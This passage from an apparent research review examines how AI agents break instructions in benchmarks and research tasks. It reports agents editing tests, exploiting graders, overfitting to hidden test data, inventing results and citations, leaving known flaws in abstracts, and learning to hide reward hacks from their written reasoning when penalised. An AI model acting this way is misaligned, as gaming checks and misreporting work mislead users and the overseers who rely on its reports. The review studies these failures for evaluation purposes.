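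Thaman also compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from examples, exploited 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of the time. R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. The gap is consistent with reinforcement learning encouraging shortcuts, but the two models' training differed in other ways too. Thaman also reports the gap for each type of task, but the overall rates are safer to use. Some of the rates by task type, such as 0.4%, are too small for the number of runs described, in which a single exploit would be about 1%.

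Harder versions of the tasks offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete without them, a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a low rate on easy tasks may not hold on difficult ones. In tasks that linked several steps together, exploits increased most sharply at the fifth step, the first one whose result the agent could not check for itself.

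### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to judge whether it broke a rule knowingly, but training can change what a model writes there. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's reasoning. The model learned to mention shortcuts less often but did not take fewer.

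Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which a penalty could affect the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

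These figures count shortcuts rather than broken instructions, but they affect how to interpret a trajectory. An agent that breaks a rule without mentioning it may have lost track of the rule, or training may have discouraged it from writing about breaking rules. Counting the breaches an agent acknowledged therefore gives only a minimum for the number it committed knowingly.

### Forgotten rules, unclear rules and the pull of the score

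The violations have at least three possible explanations, each with a different remedy. If the rule is no longer in the agent's context, restoring it should prevent the violation, as it did in Chen's compaction experiment. If the rule is ambiguous, clearer wording should help. If training has taught the model to pursue high scores, violations should continue even when the rule is clear and recent, but become rarer when breaking it no longer raises the score.

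The agent that misused the API key may well have lost track of the rule. That probably doesn't explain the cheating on ImpossibleBench's short problems, where the ban was in the same prompt as the task.

Ambiguity probably explains the mislabeled BFCL file and some of the cheating under ImpossibleBench's looser prompts. But "do not modify the tests" is hard to misread, and o3 still cheated a third of the time when the prompt spelled out what to do.

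Many of the remaining cases are consistent with agents having learned to pursue the score. In PostTrainBench, two of the clearest violations followed hours or repeated rounds of failure. In ImpossibleBench, allowing agents several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Thaman's results on harder tasks and the comparison of DeepSeek models also fit this explanation. However, harder tasks also tend to take longer, which gives the agent more chances to lose track of a rule.

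More charitably, the user in PostTrainBench asked for the highest possible score, so an agent that breaks a rule to get it may be giving that instruction too much weight. This is still a violation, but stating that the rules take priority over the score might be enough to prevent it.

A controlled version of PostTrainBench could help separate these causes. In some runs, the harness would repeat the rules before each round of training. In others, it would correct misleading dataset labels. In a third group, the researchers would grade the model on new, unpublished questions and tell the agent so, which would remove most of the benefit of training on the old test set. Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, the model and the harness, but not these conditions.

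Researchers could also save a copy of the run from just before a violation and ask the agent in that copy to list its rules. If the list includes the rule the agent broke, the agent had not forgotten it. Using a copy keeps the question from reminding the agent of its rules in the original run.

The explanation that training causes agents to break stated rules now rests mostly on comparisons between finished models. Testing it would require measurements during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and this method could be applied to rule-breaking.

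Rule-breaking to raise a score doesn't appear in every evaluation. Reviewers of complete research runs in AutoResearchEval found agents fitting their work to the grader, but experts who graded long projects in the shadow evaluations found no reward hacking. Later sections discuss both.

### Removing the opportunity

Developers don't need to settle the cause before making violations harder. Thaman hardened the test environment in four ways:

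- moving files that contained hints or answers out of the agent's reach
- running the grader outside the agent's workspace, with stricter checks on the format of results
- varying intermediate file names or codes between runs
- verifying that the agent had done each step

Together, these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Each change alone reduced it by 20% to 42%. Agents still completed about as many tasks, 82.8% compared with 83.2% before the changes.

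When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them prevented most of this drop. This restriction worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop agents from writing code that passed the tests and violated the instructions.

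PostTrainBench is harder to protect because its test questions are public and its agents need the internet. Misuse of the API key would be easier to prevent, because a separate computer could hold the key, run the evaluation and return only the score to the agent.

Hardening limits what an agent can do but does not make it more likely to follow rules. If the shop's developer makes the test folder read-only, the agent will not edit the old tests, but it may still write an export command that works only on the orders in those tests. Researchers who want to know whether agents obey a rule also need some runs in which the agents can break it.

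## What reviewers find in complete research runs

Most checks on rule-following test for an expected failure, such as an edit to a protected file, so they miss failures that nobody thought of. They also rarely show how much broken instructions matter compared with other mistakes. Some researchers have therefore had experts or judge models read complete research runs, including the code, data and final paper, and label everything that went wrong.

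Early work in this direction includes EXP-Bench (2025), which graded the design, code and conclusions of agents' machine-learning experiments separately, and MAST (2025), a list of failure types in multi-agent systems that includes disobeying the task specification. But MAST's labels came from records of conversations and tool calls. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such records can't reveal failures that show up only in the files an agent produces.

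### Pass rates on physics research

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 56 research projects that 42 physicists had carried out themselves, taking about 270 days each on average. The agent receives a brief like one a senior scientist might give at the start of a project. It has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the research, and deliver numerical results and a paper.

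A script checks the numbers against reference values. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reads the paper and the trajectory and applies a rubric written by the task's author. To pass, a run must get every number right and meet every rubric criterion that the author marked as essential.

The table shows results from November 2026 for some of the 26 configurations tested, averaged over three attempts at each task.

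| Model and harness | Correct numbers | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, maximum effort | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, next effort level down | 38.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code | 15.5% | 6.5% |
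| Grok 4.7 in Grok Build | 16.7% | 4.2% |

With only 56 tasks, the differences between the top models are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 17.9% to 36.9%, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra is not statistically significant. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 77 of its 168 runs but failed an essential criterion in 31 of those.

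### What the 26% counts

To find out why runs failed, You et al. studied all 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra at the lower of its two effort levels. The physicist who wrote each task read the trajectories and explained the failures. Six physicists then checked these explanations against the trajectories and created labels for the recurring problems.

In the first round of grading, 25 of the 168 runs passed and 143 failed. Reviewers found that the agent had missed or misunderstood its instructions in 37 of the failed runs. These 37 runs came from 16 of the 56 tasks and make up 26% of the failed runs and 22% of all runs. Both percentages are approximate, because the team later repaired and reran some tasks, and the count of 37 comes from the final review while the count of 143 comes from the first round.

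Each run can have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. The four most common were:

| Label | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that was not rigorous enough | 48% |
| Missing expert intuition | 34% |
| Poor use of the literature | 27% |
| Instructions missed or misunderstood | 26% |

These categories overlap. In 14 of the 37 runs with an instruction failure, reviewers recorded no other mistake by the agent. Those 14 are about 10% of all failed runs. Reviewers also found weak reasoning in 14 of the other 23 runs. For all 23, it's unclear from the labels whether the agent would have passed if it had followed its instructions.

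Weak reasoning was nearly twice as common, and an agent can reason badly while doing everything it was told. A typical case is a circular check, in which the agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the result passes however wrong it is. Clearer instructions would not prevent this unless they specified an independent check.

### Instructions that the agent missed

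Some of the 37 failures are omissions. One task, on how glass changes as it ages, required a comparison of two models. All three runs passed every numerical test but left out the comparison. In a task on metallic glass, one run omitted energy and force measurements that the brief required.

In other runs the agent used a different method from the one requested. One task in condensed matter physics required the agent to start from a particular mathematical expression, but it started elsewhere in all three runs. Another required a general method of simplifying a class of models. The agent passed every numerical test but mostly relied on a symmetry argument that worked only in a special case. This would not have been apparent from the numerical results alone, and it would have misled a physicist who planned to reuse the method on other models.

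A few labels are debatable. In a task about a chain of atoms, the brief mentioned that the experiment operated in a "nearest-neighbor-Rydberg-blockade regime", where an excited atom prevents its neighbors from being excited. The reviewers took this to mean the agent should simplify its model or discard some measurements, and labeled all three runs as instruction failures. But their notes on the same task list this assumption as unclear.

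The people judging the instructions already knew the expected answer, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. You et al. reduced this problem by having a second physicist review each task and by rechecking the labels.

Reviewers labeled none of the 168 runs as reward hacking. In one run, the agent tried to open papers published after the task's cutoff date, the closest case in the reviewers' notes to deliberately breaking a rule. The setup may partly explain the absence of reward hacking, because these agents, unlike those in PostTrainBench, had no known test set to train on.

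### Nine runs that should have passed

The reviewers also found nine runs that had failed through no fault of the agent. In one, the agent's method was correct, but the task required such a large calculation that the program hit a run-time error. In another, the agent was penalized because a convention in the instructions was ambiguous. In a third, the software that read the paper dropped a minus sign, so a correct value appeared wrong.

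Counting these nine runs as passes would raise the total from 25 to 34 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The share of failed runs with an instruction failure would rise from 26% to 28%. The nine are only 6% of the failed runs, but they change the pass rate more because so few runs passed.

After the team repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected runs, GPT-6 Astra passed 19.6% of the time, close to the corrected figure. The other models benefited from the same repairs, but nobody read their runs as closely, so some of their runs may still be wrongly marked as failures.

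The choice of judge model also affects how many runs pass. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of Claude Opus 5.5's first-round runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 itself passed 44. For GPT-6 Astra's runs, the two judges' totals were close, at 25 and 26.

### When the agent chooses its own method

Fei and colleagues covered many more runs in AutoResearchEval. They turned 100 published papers from seven fields of science into tasks and ran each task once with each of eight pairings of model and harness, for 800 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not the newer models that led the physics results.

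In 70 of the tasks, the agent received only the scientific background and an open question. The other 30 also set a measurable target, such as beating a published result. None of the tasks prescribed a method. Experts read some of the runs and sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns. A judge model with access to the code, logs, data and report then examined all 800 runs and found an average of 16 of these patterns in each.

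Only some of these research failures are also failures to follow instructions. Identifying those requires checking the prompt, which did not specify a method but did set rules for how to work and what to report.

| Pattern | Share of runs | Did it break an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw noticed but left uncorrected | 82.5% | Usually not, because the prompt asked for a review but not a revision |
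| Code differs from the described method | 72.1% | Only if the report described work the agent had not done |
| Metric does not fit the research question | 68.1% | Only if the task stated what to measure |
| Hypothesis that nothing could disprove | 44.6% | Yes, the prompt required one that could be proved wrong |
| Invented citations or research steps | 39.0% | Yes, the prompt banned citing unread sources and asked for the methods actually used |
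| Invented results | 15.6% | Yes, the prompt banned made-up numbers |
| Goal drift | 7.8% | Yes, the agent strayed from the user's objective |

The figure for code that differs from the described method is based on comparing the code with the agent's own plan. Changing that plan for a good reason doesn't violate the user's instructions, but it is a problem if the report still describes the old plan. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash reported using an advanced calculation of the energy that orbiting objects lose as gravitational waves, but its code used a simple formula with coefficients the agent had typed in. The user had left the choice of method open, but the prompt asked for a methods section describing what the agent built or ran, so the report broke an instruction.

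The 68.1% for unsuitable metrics is even harder to interpret. In Fei and colleagues' example, Claude Sonnet 5 measured how digital tool use differed between small firms of different sizes, and the judge faulted it because the original paper had measured prediction error. But the task withheld the paper's findings, including the quantities it reported, so the agent may have had no way to know which measure was expected. A user who had asked only the open question might accept the agent's choice, though one who had asked for prediction error would have good reason to complain.

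FIRE-Bench (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, distinguishes goal deviation, where an agent pursues a different question, from method deviation, where it uses a different procedure. If a user specifies only the question, goal deviation is a failure to follow instructions, but method deviation may be a legitimate choice.

Agents can also follow an instruction in form only. The prompt required them to state what result would prove their hypothesis wrong. GLM-5.2 proposed that three areas of research had not yet merged into one field, and said this hypothesis would be wrong if more than half of the papers combined all three. The way it had collected the papers made that result practically impossible, and only about 0.67% of the papers combined all three areas.

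### Goal drift is rare

Goal drift is the clearest instruction failure in the table, and the judge found it in only 62 of the 800 runs, 21 of them by Qwen3.7-Max. In one of these, Qwen3.7-Max built a simulation of people and AI processing archives together and got a usable result. It then decided that its measure of success was flawed, designed a new one, found the new simulation too slow and began simplifying it. Each step was reasonable on its own, but together they led the agent away from answering the question, and the run ended before it had delivered anything.

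According to Fei and colleagues, most agents that pursued the wrong goal did so from the start. Misreading the task was therefore a larger problem than drifting from it in these runs, which averaged 92 steps and had a four-hour limit. Wen and McMillan found that compliance declined in coding sessions, but they tracked small rules that applied repeatedly. The two findings are compatible because an agent can forget to write a required comment while still working toward the right goal.

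### A known formula in place of a learned model

One of the 30 tasks with a measurable target asked the agent to learn from examples how to solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over space or time. Each training example paired a problem's conditions with its solution. The agent was supposed to learn the general relationship between them, known as a solution operator, and apply it to new inputs. The benchmark scored relative error, which is the size of the prediction's error divided by the size of the true solution.

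For one equation, the task's README file happened to state the exact solution:

u(x) = sin(πx)

The agent's submission for this equation only evaluated the formula at the test points. It fitted no model and never read the training data. The agent had checked that the formula gave zero at x = −1 and x = 1, as the problem required. The relative error was almost zero because the formula was the true solution. On a second equation, the agent again ignored the training data and derived the solution from the stated equation and starting condition.

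The agent's mathematics was correct and its score was excellent, but it had not done the task. It was asked to learn an operator from data, which could then be tried on new conditions. Instead, it returned sin(πx), which solves only one problem. The failure did not affect the score because relative error depends only on the predictions, not on how the agent obtained them.

The trajectory shows that the agent used the formula on purpose, since the agent noted that the README gave the exact solution. It is less clear whether the agent knew it was breaking an instruction, because the passages that Fei and colleagues quote don't show it restating the requirement to learn from data. The task's designers are also partly to blame for printing the answer in the README. They could have prevented the shortcut by removing the formula and adding test problems with different solutions.

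Fei and colleagues also judged a second run invalid. The agent was asked to search for the best settings for correcting errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. The agent disclosed this in a code comment. The search may well have produced that answer in an earlier session, though someone would have to run it to confirm this. If so, this failure is much milder than the first, because the agent had done the work and saved the result.

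A broader category of problems, covering fitting work to the grader and leaking test data, appeared in 10.1% of runs. On a task to detect network attacks, GLM-5.2 submitted results to the scoring service 128 times and kept the cutoff values that scored best on the hidden test data. The score therefore overstated how well the detector would work on new data, but the benchmark still accepted the run.

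### Flaws that agents found and left in place

In the most common pattern, an agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but delivered the conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical. In the review at the end of its paper, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" but left the 22.4% figure in the abstract. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken little work.

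Readers who see only the abstract will be misled, even though the paper contains the correction. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in all three runs of one physics task. It kept an incorrect rule about plus and minus signs while adjusting other settings, then claimed to have validated the result, although its appendix described the unresolved problem.

Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning they don't reliably check their work, act on what they find and reconsider their approach. They attribute this to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight pairings of model and harness.

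The prompt is another possible explanation. It told agents to reread the report as a skeptical reviewer, name its weakest point and say what evidence would change the verdict, but it didn't tell them to fix the problem. Many agents may therefore have treated the review as the final item to deliver. Leaving a discredited claim in the abstract still went against the instructions, because the prompt also asked for a conclusion that was honest about weak evidence. Every pairing faced the same task design, so agreement between them can't show whether the problem came from the models or the prompt.

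Adding a sentence that required agents to correct the flaw or withdraw the claim would help settle this. The harness could also reject the report until the agent had done one or the other. Fei and colleagues suggest such a check but did not test it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with contribution rules, agents usually fixed missing checks and disclosures once someone told them to, which gives some reason for optimism.

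### How far to trust the judge's counts

Most of these percentages depend on the judge model. Fei and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 50 runs, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On individual patterns, the judge scored 0.75 against the experts, while the experts scored 0.85 with one another. A simpler judge that saw only the transcript scored 0.53, so access to the files seems to have made a large difference. The experts confirmed 85.4% of the patterns the judge reported, and the judge found 80.7% of those the experts reported.

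Overall agreement is good, but the paper does not report it for each pattern. Agreement is probably higher on whether a code file contradicts a report than on whether an agent was skeptical enough. The authors are less confident in labels that depend on the agent's reasoning, including those for uncorrected flaws. The experts also refined the definitions over five rounds on the same 50 runs, so agreement on other runs could be lower.

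A bigger concern is that the judge had to meet a quota. Its instructions asked for 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, or fewer if the run offered little to analyze. An automatic check rejected reports with too few problems, and the judge then had to try again and find at least five more. A human reviewer with such a quota would also report problems in sound work. The judge had to give concrete evidence for each problem, which limits outright invention, but the quota still encourages it to report minor ones. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high.

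The judge had to find at least ten problems in how the agent carried out its experiments, but only two that spanned more than one stage, the group that includes goal drift. This difference in quotas could make drift look rarer than it is.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, since every model faced the same quotas. The models differed most in how often they invented results, which the judge found in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Uncorrected flaws were common for every model, from 60 of 100 runs for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 92 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max.

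### When the method is prescribed

An agent that departs from a method has clearly failed to follow instructions only if someone specified the method. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies and told them which tools, settings, comparisons and filters to use. These were the ones the original scientists had used, but the prompts did not reveal the scientists' results. Agents could choose a reasonable default only when a detail was missing. They also had to write a methods file disclosing every substitution, skipped step and failed command.

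The runs averaged 6.8 hours and 695 requests to the model. Across the 20 tasks, agents had to produce 138 files, such as tables showing which genes were more active in one group of animals than another. A script compared each file with the published version. Koch and colleagues set the passing score at the level where experts thought a file kept the main biological meaning of the published version.

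GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 48% of files passing in the average task. Kimi K3 followed with 47%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 46% each. Many of the failures had little to do with following instructions. The 13 models averaged 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data, compared with 37% on those with less than 50.

To separate the causes, a judge model (GPT-5.5) read a condensed record of each run and could assign up to ten failure labels. Several of them describe departures from the instructions:

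- **Wrong method:** the agent used a materially different tool or statistical approach from the one prescribed.
- **Misconfigured method:** it used the right method with the wrong settings, comparisons or filters.
- **Incomplete data:** it analyzed fewer samples or conditions than the prompt specified.
- **Wrong output format:** it used the wrong file name, columns or units.

This judge did not have to assign any labels, unlike the one in AutoResearchEval, which had a quota, and it needed concrete evidence for each label it did assign. The three best models each received 31 to 51 labels over 20 runs, or about two per run, while the two weakest received 102 to 117, or more than five per run. These totals include failures such as software that would not install. Koch and colleagues chart the mix of labels for each model but give numbers only for the totals, so we can't calculate a precise rate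 for wrong or misconfigured methods. The experts checked the scores of the files but not the judge's labels, which adds to the uncertainty.

The label for misconfigured methods was less common in the lowest-scoring runs than in the rest, probably because an agent has to get far enough to run a method before it can choose the wrong settings. An agent that gives up during installation breaks no rule about settings, so a simple count of misconfigured methods can make weak agents look more obedient than strong ones. A fair rate would count only the runs in which the agent reached the relevant step, just as OctoBench leaves out rules whose conditions never arose.

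The effect of format errors is easier to measure. Claude Opus 5 used the wrong format for some of its files on three tasks. In one, the prompt specified column names such as `col0_gene_id`, but the agent used its own labels, such as `Col-0`, so the script treated those columns as missing. Claude Opus 5 finished seventh overall with 41%. With the three tasks removed for every model, it came second with 45.5%, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.8%. These scores imply that Claude Opus 5 averaged about 13% on the three tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 60%.

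A biologist reading the file would probably have understood the new column names, so the low score overstates the harm to a human reader. But in a real project another program often reads the file next, and that program would fail as the script did. Most of the other models got these names right, so the instruction was reasonable.

Substituting a method can be more defensible. If a prescribed tool will not install, using a similar one and saying so may serve the user better than stopping. The judge's definition counts any substitution that the prompt didn't permit, whether or not the agent disclosed it. Disclosure matters a lot to scientists, who can review and redo a substitution they know about but may unknowingly publish a result that relies on a hidden one. Comparing each agent's methods file with its trajectory would show how many substitutions were hidden.

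## Long open-ended projects graded by experts

The physics and biology agents had a known result to reach, whereas a researcher starting a new project has no reference answer and may spend months on it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents under conditions closer to a new project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study.

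The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question. But the grading takes experts days, so the study covers only two papers.

### Two questions, six days each

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Personas paper asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN paper concerned a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model's accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from its reference examples, and the agent had to design an alarm for such drops.

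Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a harness that can run models from different companies. Each agent had $3,000 of model credits, further credits for GPUs, a virtual computer and open access to the internet. The original deadline was 120 hours, and the researchers later added 24. The agents could start additional agents, called subagents, to take on part of the work, and could check their spending and remaining time at any moment.

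The authors rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1. Africa called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work.

### What happened to each instruction

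Kirgis and colleagues name instruction drift as one of five main causes of failure. They report that the agents acknowledged their rules early and then ignored them, though some instructions were firmer than others. The other four causes were poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, reluctance to abandon dead ends, and poor awareness of time and money.

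| Instruction | What the agents did | Was it a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent rates the exploration as sufficient | Settled on a method after 5 hours (Personas) and on a main finding 40 hours ahead of plan (TabPFN) | Unclear |
| Get a review from refine.ink, a paid tool | One of the two agents did | Yes, in one run |
| Keep the paper's main content to nine pages | Both papers ran onto a tenth page | Yes |
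| Keep the abstract within a set length | Both abstracts were too long | Yes |
| Use the remaining budget | Both agents spent less than half of their model credits | Not strictly, because the researchers only encouraged it |
| Double-check the work of subagents | The main agents caught all five false results that the researchers found | No |

The exploration rule is the hardest to judge. Kirgis and colleagues added it because agents in their pilot runs had committed to an approach too quickly. It barred the agent from writing the paper for 48 hours, but a subagent could waive it, and the researchers don't say in their discussion of instruction drift whether one did. The rule also didn't limit when the agent could choose a method, so an agent that chose one after five hours and then ran experiments on it for two days would have complied.

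The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it dropped two after a quick test of the third gave some positive results. This broke the agent's own plan. Whether it also broke the user's instruction depends on the waiver.

Skipping refine.ink is a plain omission. The researchers considered it the strongest reviewer available and had given each agent one review credit worth $60. The agents also had two free tools and gave too much weight to the more lenient one, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

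Exceeding the page limit had the most direct consequence, because NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review. The extra length may be partly excusable, since the researchers found the submitted drafts so hard to read that they asked for a more accessible rewrite, and fuller explanations can add length. But the agents had to meet both requirements and could have checked the page count of the finished file.

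The budget was an upper limit, so underspending broke no rule. The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. That was a poor decision, since its goal was a publishable paper. Kirgis and colleagues point to similar behavior on PostTrainBench. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

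### Did the agents lose their rules to compaction?

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift to compaction and to agents' limited skill at managing their own context over several days. This is plausible, because summaries often dropped such limits in the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. But nobody tested this explanation here by restoring the rules to the context and checking whether the agents then obeyed them, as Chen did with shorter tasks.

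The explanation fits some failures better than others. The page and abstract limits mattered most at the end, days after the agent had first read them. But the Personas agent stopped exploring after only five hours, which is hardly a slow decline over a week, though its context could have filled up more than once by then.

A software bug also crashed sessions when OpenClaw's agent loop conflicted with a feature of Anthropic's models. The researchers changed the harness to reset the session after a crash and direct the agent to its project files, with a short summary of the error. There were 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. A rule could therefore have disappeared in a reset instead of a compaction.

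Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs had very different numbers of resets but similar failures. That argument is weak for lost instructions. A single reset can remove an instruction, so five resets might do as much damage as 14.

The researchers also repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time limit and model budget. On every turn, the agent read a single file containing nearly all of the instructions, so compaction was very unlikely to have hidden them. If the agent had still broken the same rules, compaction would be a poor explanation for the original failures.

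According to Kirgis and colleagues, the repeat reproduced nearly every failure mode. They describe experiments too small to support a conclusion, the lack of a novel contribution, badly formatted figures, missing appendices and poor budgeting. They don't say, rule by rule, whether the agent met the page limit, kept the abstract short or explored for long enough. The repeat is therefore good evidence that the weak research was not peculiar to OpenClaw or Claude, but it provides little evidence about the cause of instruction drift.

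GPT-5.6 Sol's run also casts doubt on how much the exploration rule would have helped. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of those two days trying different hypotheses and began larger experiments on one of them only after most of the money had gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper. It explored at length and still produced a poor paper, so the two Claude agents might well have failed even if they had explored for the full 48 hours.

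The study includes five runs: two pilots in which Claude Opus 4.8 had no extended reasoning, the two main runs, and the repeat. The failures were similar across all five. But the runs covered the same two questions, and four used the same model and harness, so they are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

### What the agents did well

The agents completed nearly all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. In the TabPFN run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system folder, and the agent found and fixed the problem. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that required human help.

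This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Before the experiments, the researchers surveyed twelve of them, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Their predictions about the quality of the research were more accurate, with a median probability of 30% that the researchers would rate a paper as at least a weak accept.

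Both authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent also produced a result that Africa considered significant. Researchers had previously found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more broadly. The agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, and that model didn't misbehave more broadly.

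Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code that the agents saved, and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. Instead, the agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the experiments failed. Once, a replication seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding. A positive result would have made a better paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

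Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking. The agents also had less opportunity to cheat than those in PostTrainBench, because cheating would have required deceiving reviewers who read their papers closely.

The logs did contain one security lapse, in which an agent saved an access token, a kind of password, to its code repository.

### Newer models

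Kirgis and colleagues published their work in August 2026 and planned to repeat it on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. No follow-up appears to have come out by early December, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models.

The closest substitute is a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which required agents to invent a training technique as effective as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Both findings suggest that open-ended research remains difficult for newer agents,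 but they don't establish whether those agents would now stay within a page limit.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI has tested more recent models on a wider range of tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. These covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, its own Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

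Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its staff. The score is the share of rubric items the work met, and only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that a 65% score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items they met may be the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

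The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the task of analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

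No model passed any task, but Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look less capable than they are.

A rubric score also combines missed instructions with every other kind of fault, so it doesn't measure the rate of either. The individual examples are more useful. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited them to so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Setting the limit so low was poor judgment, and interpreting the result this way was a more serious error. A careful researcher would have investigated the missing answers without being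 told to.

Another example is closer to a missed instruction. Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style, but it included too much information. An Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple chart. The agent could have inferred that standard from the examples, as a good engineer infers unstated requirements from existing code.

Most of the other weaknesses Hong found in research tasks were also matters of judgment. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let a model decide when its work is good enough.

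### Poor judgment and missed instructions

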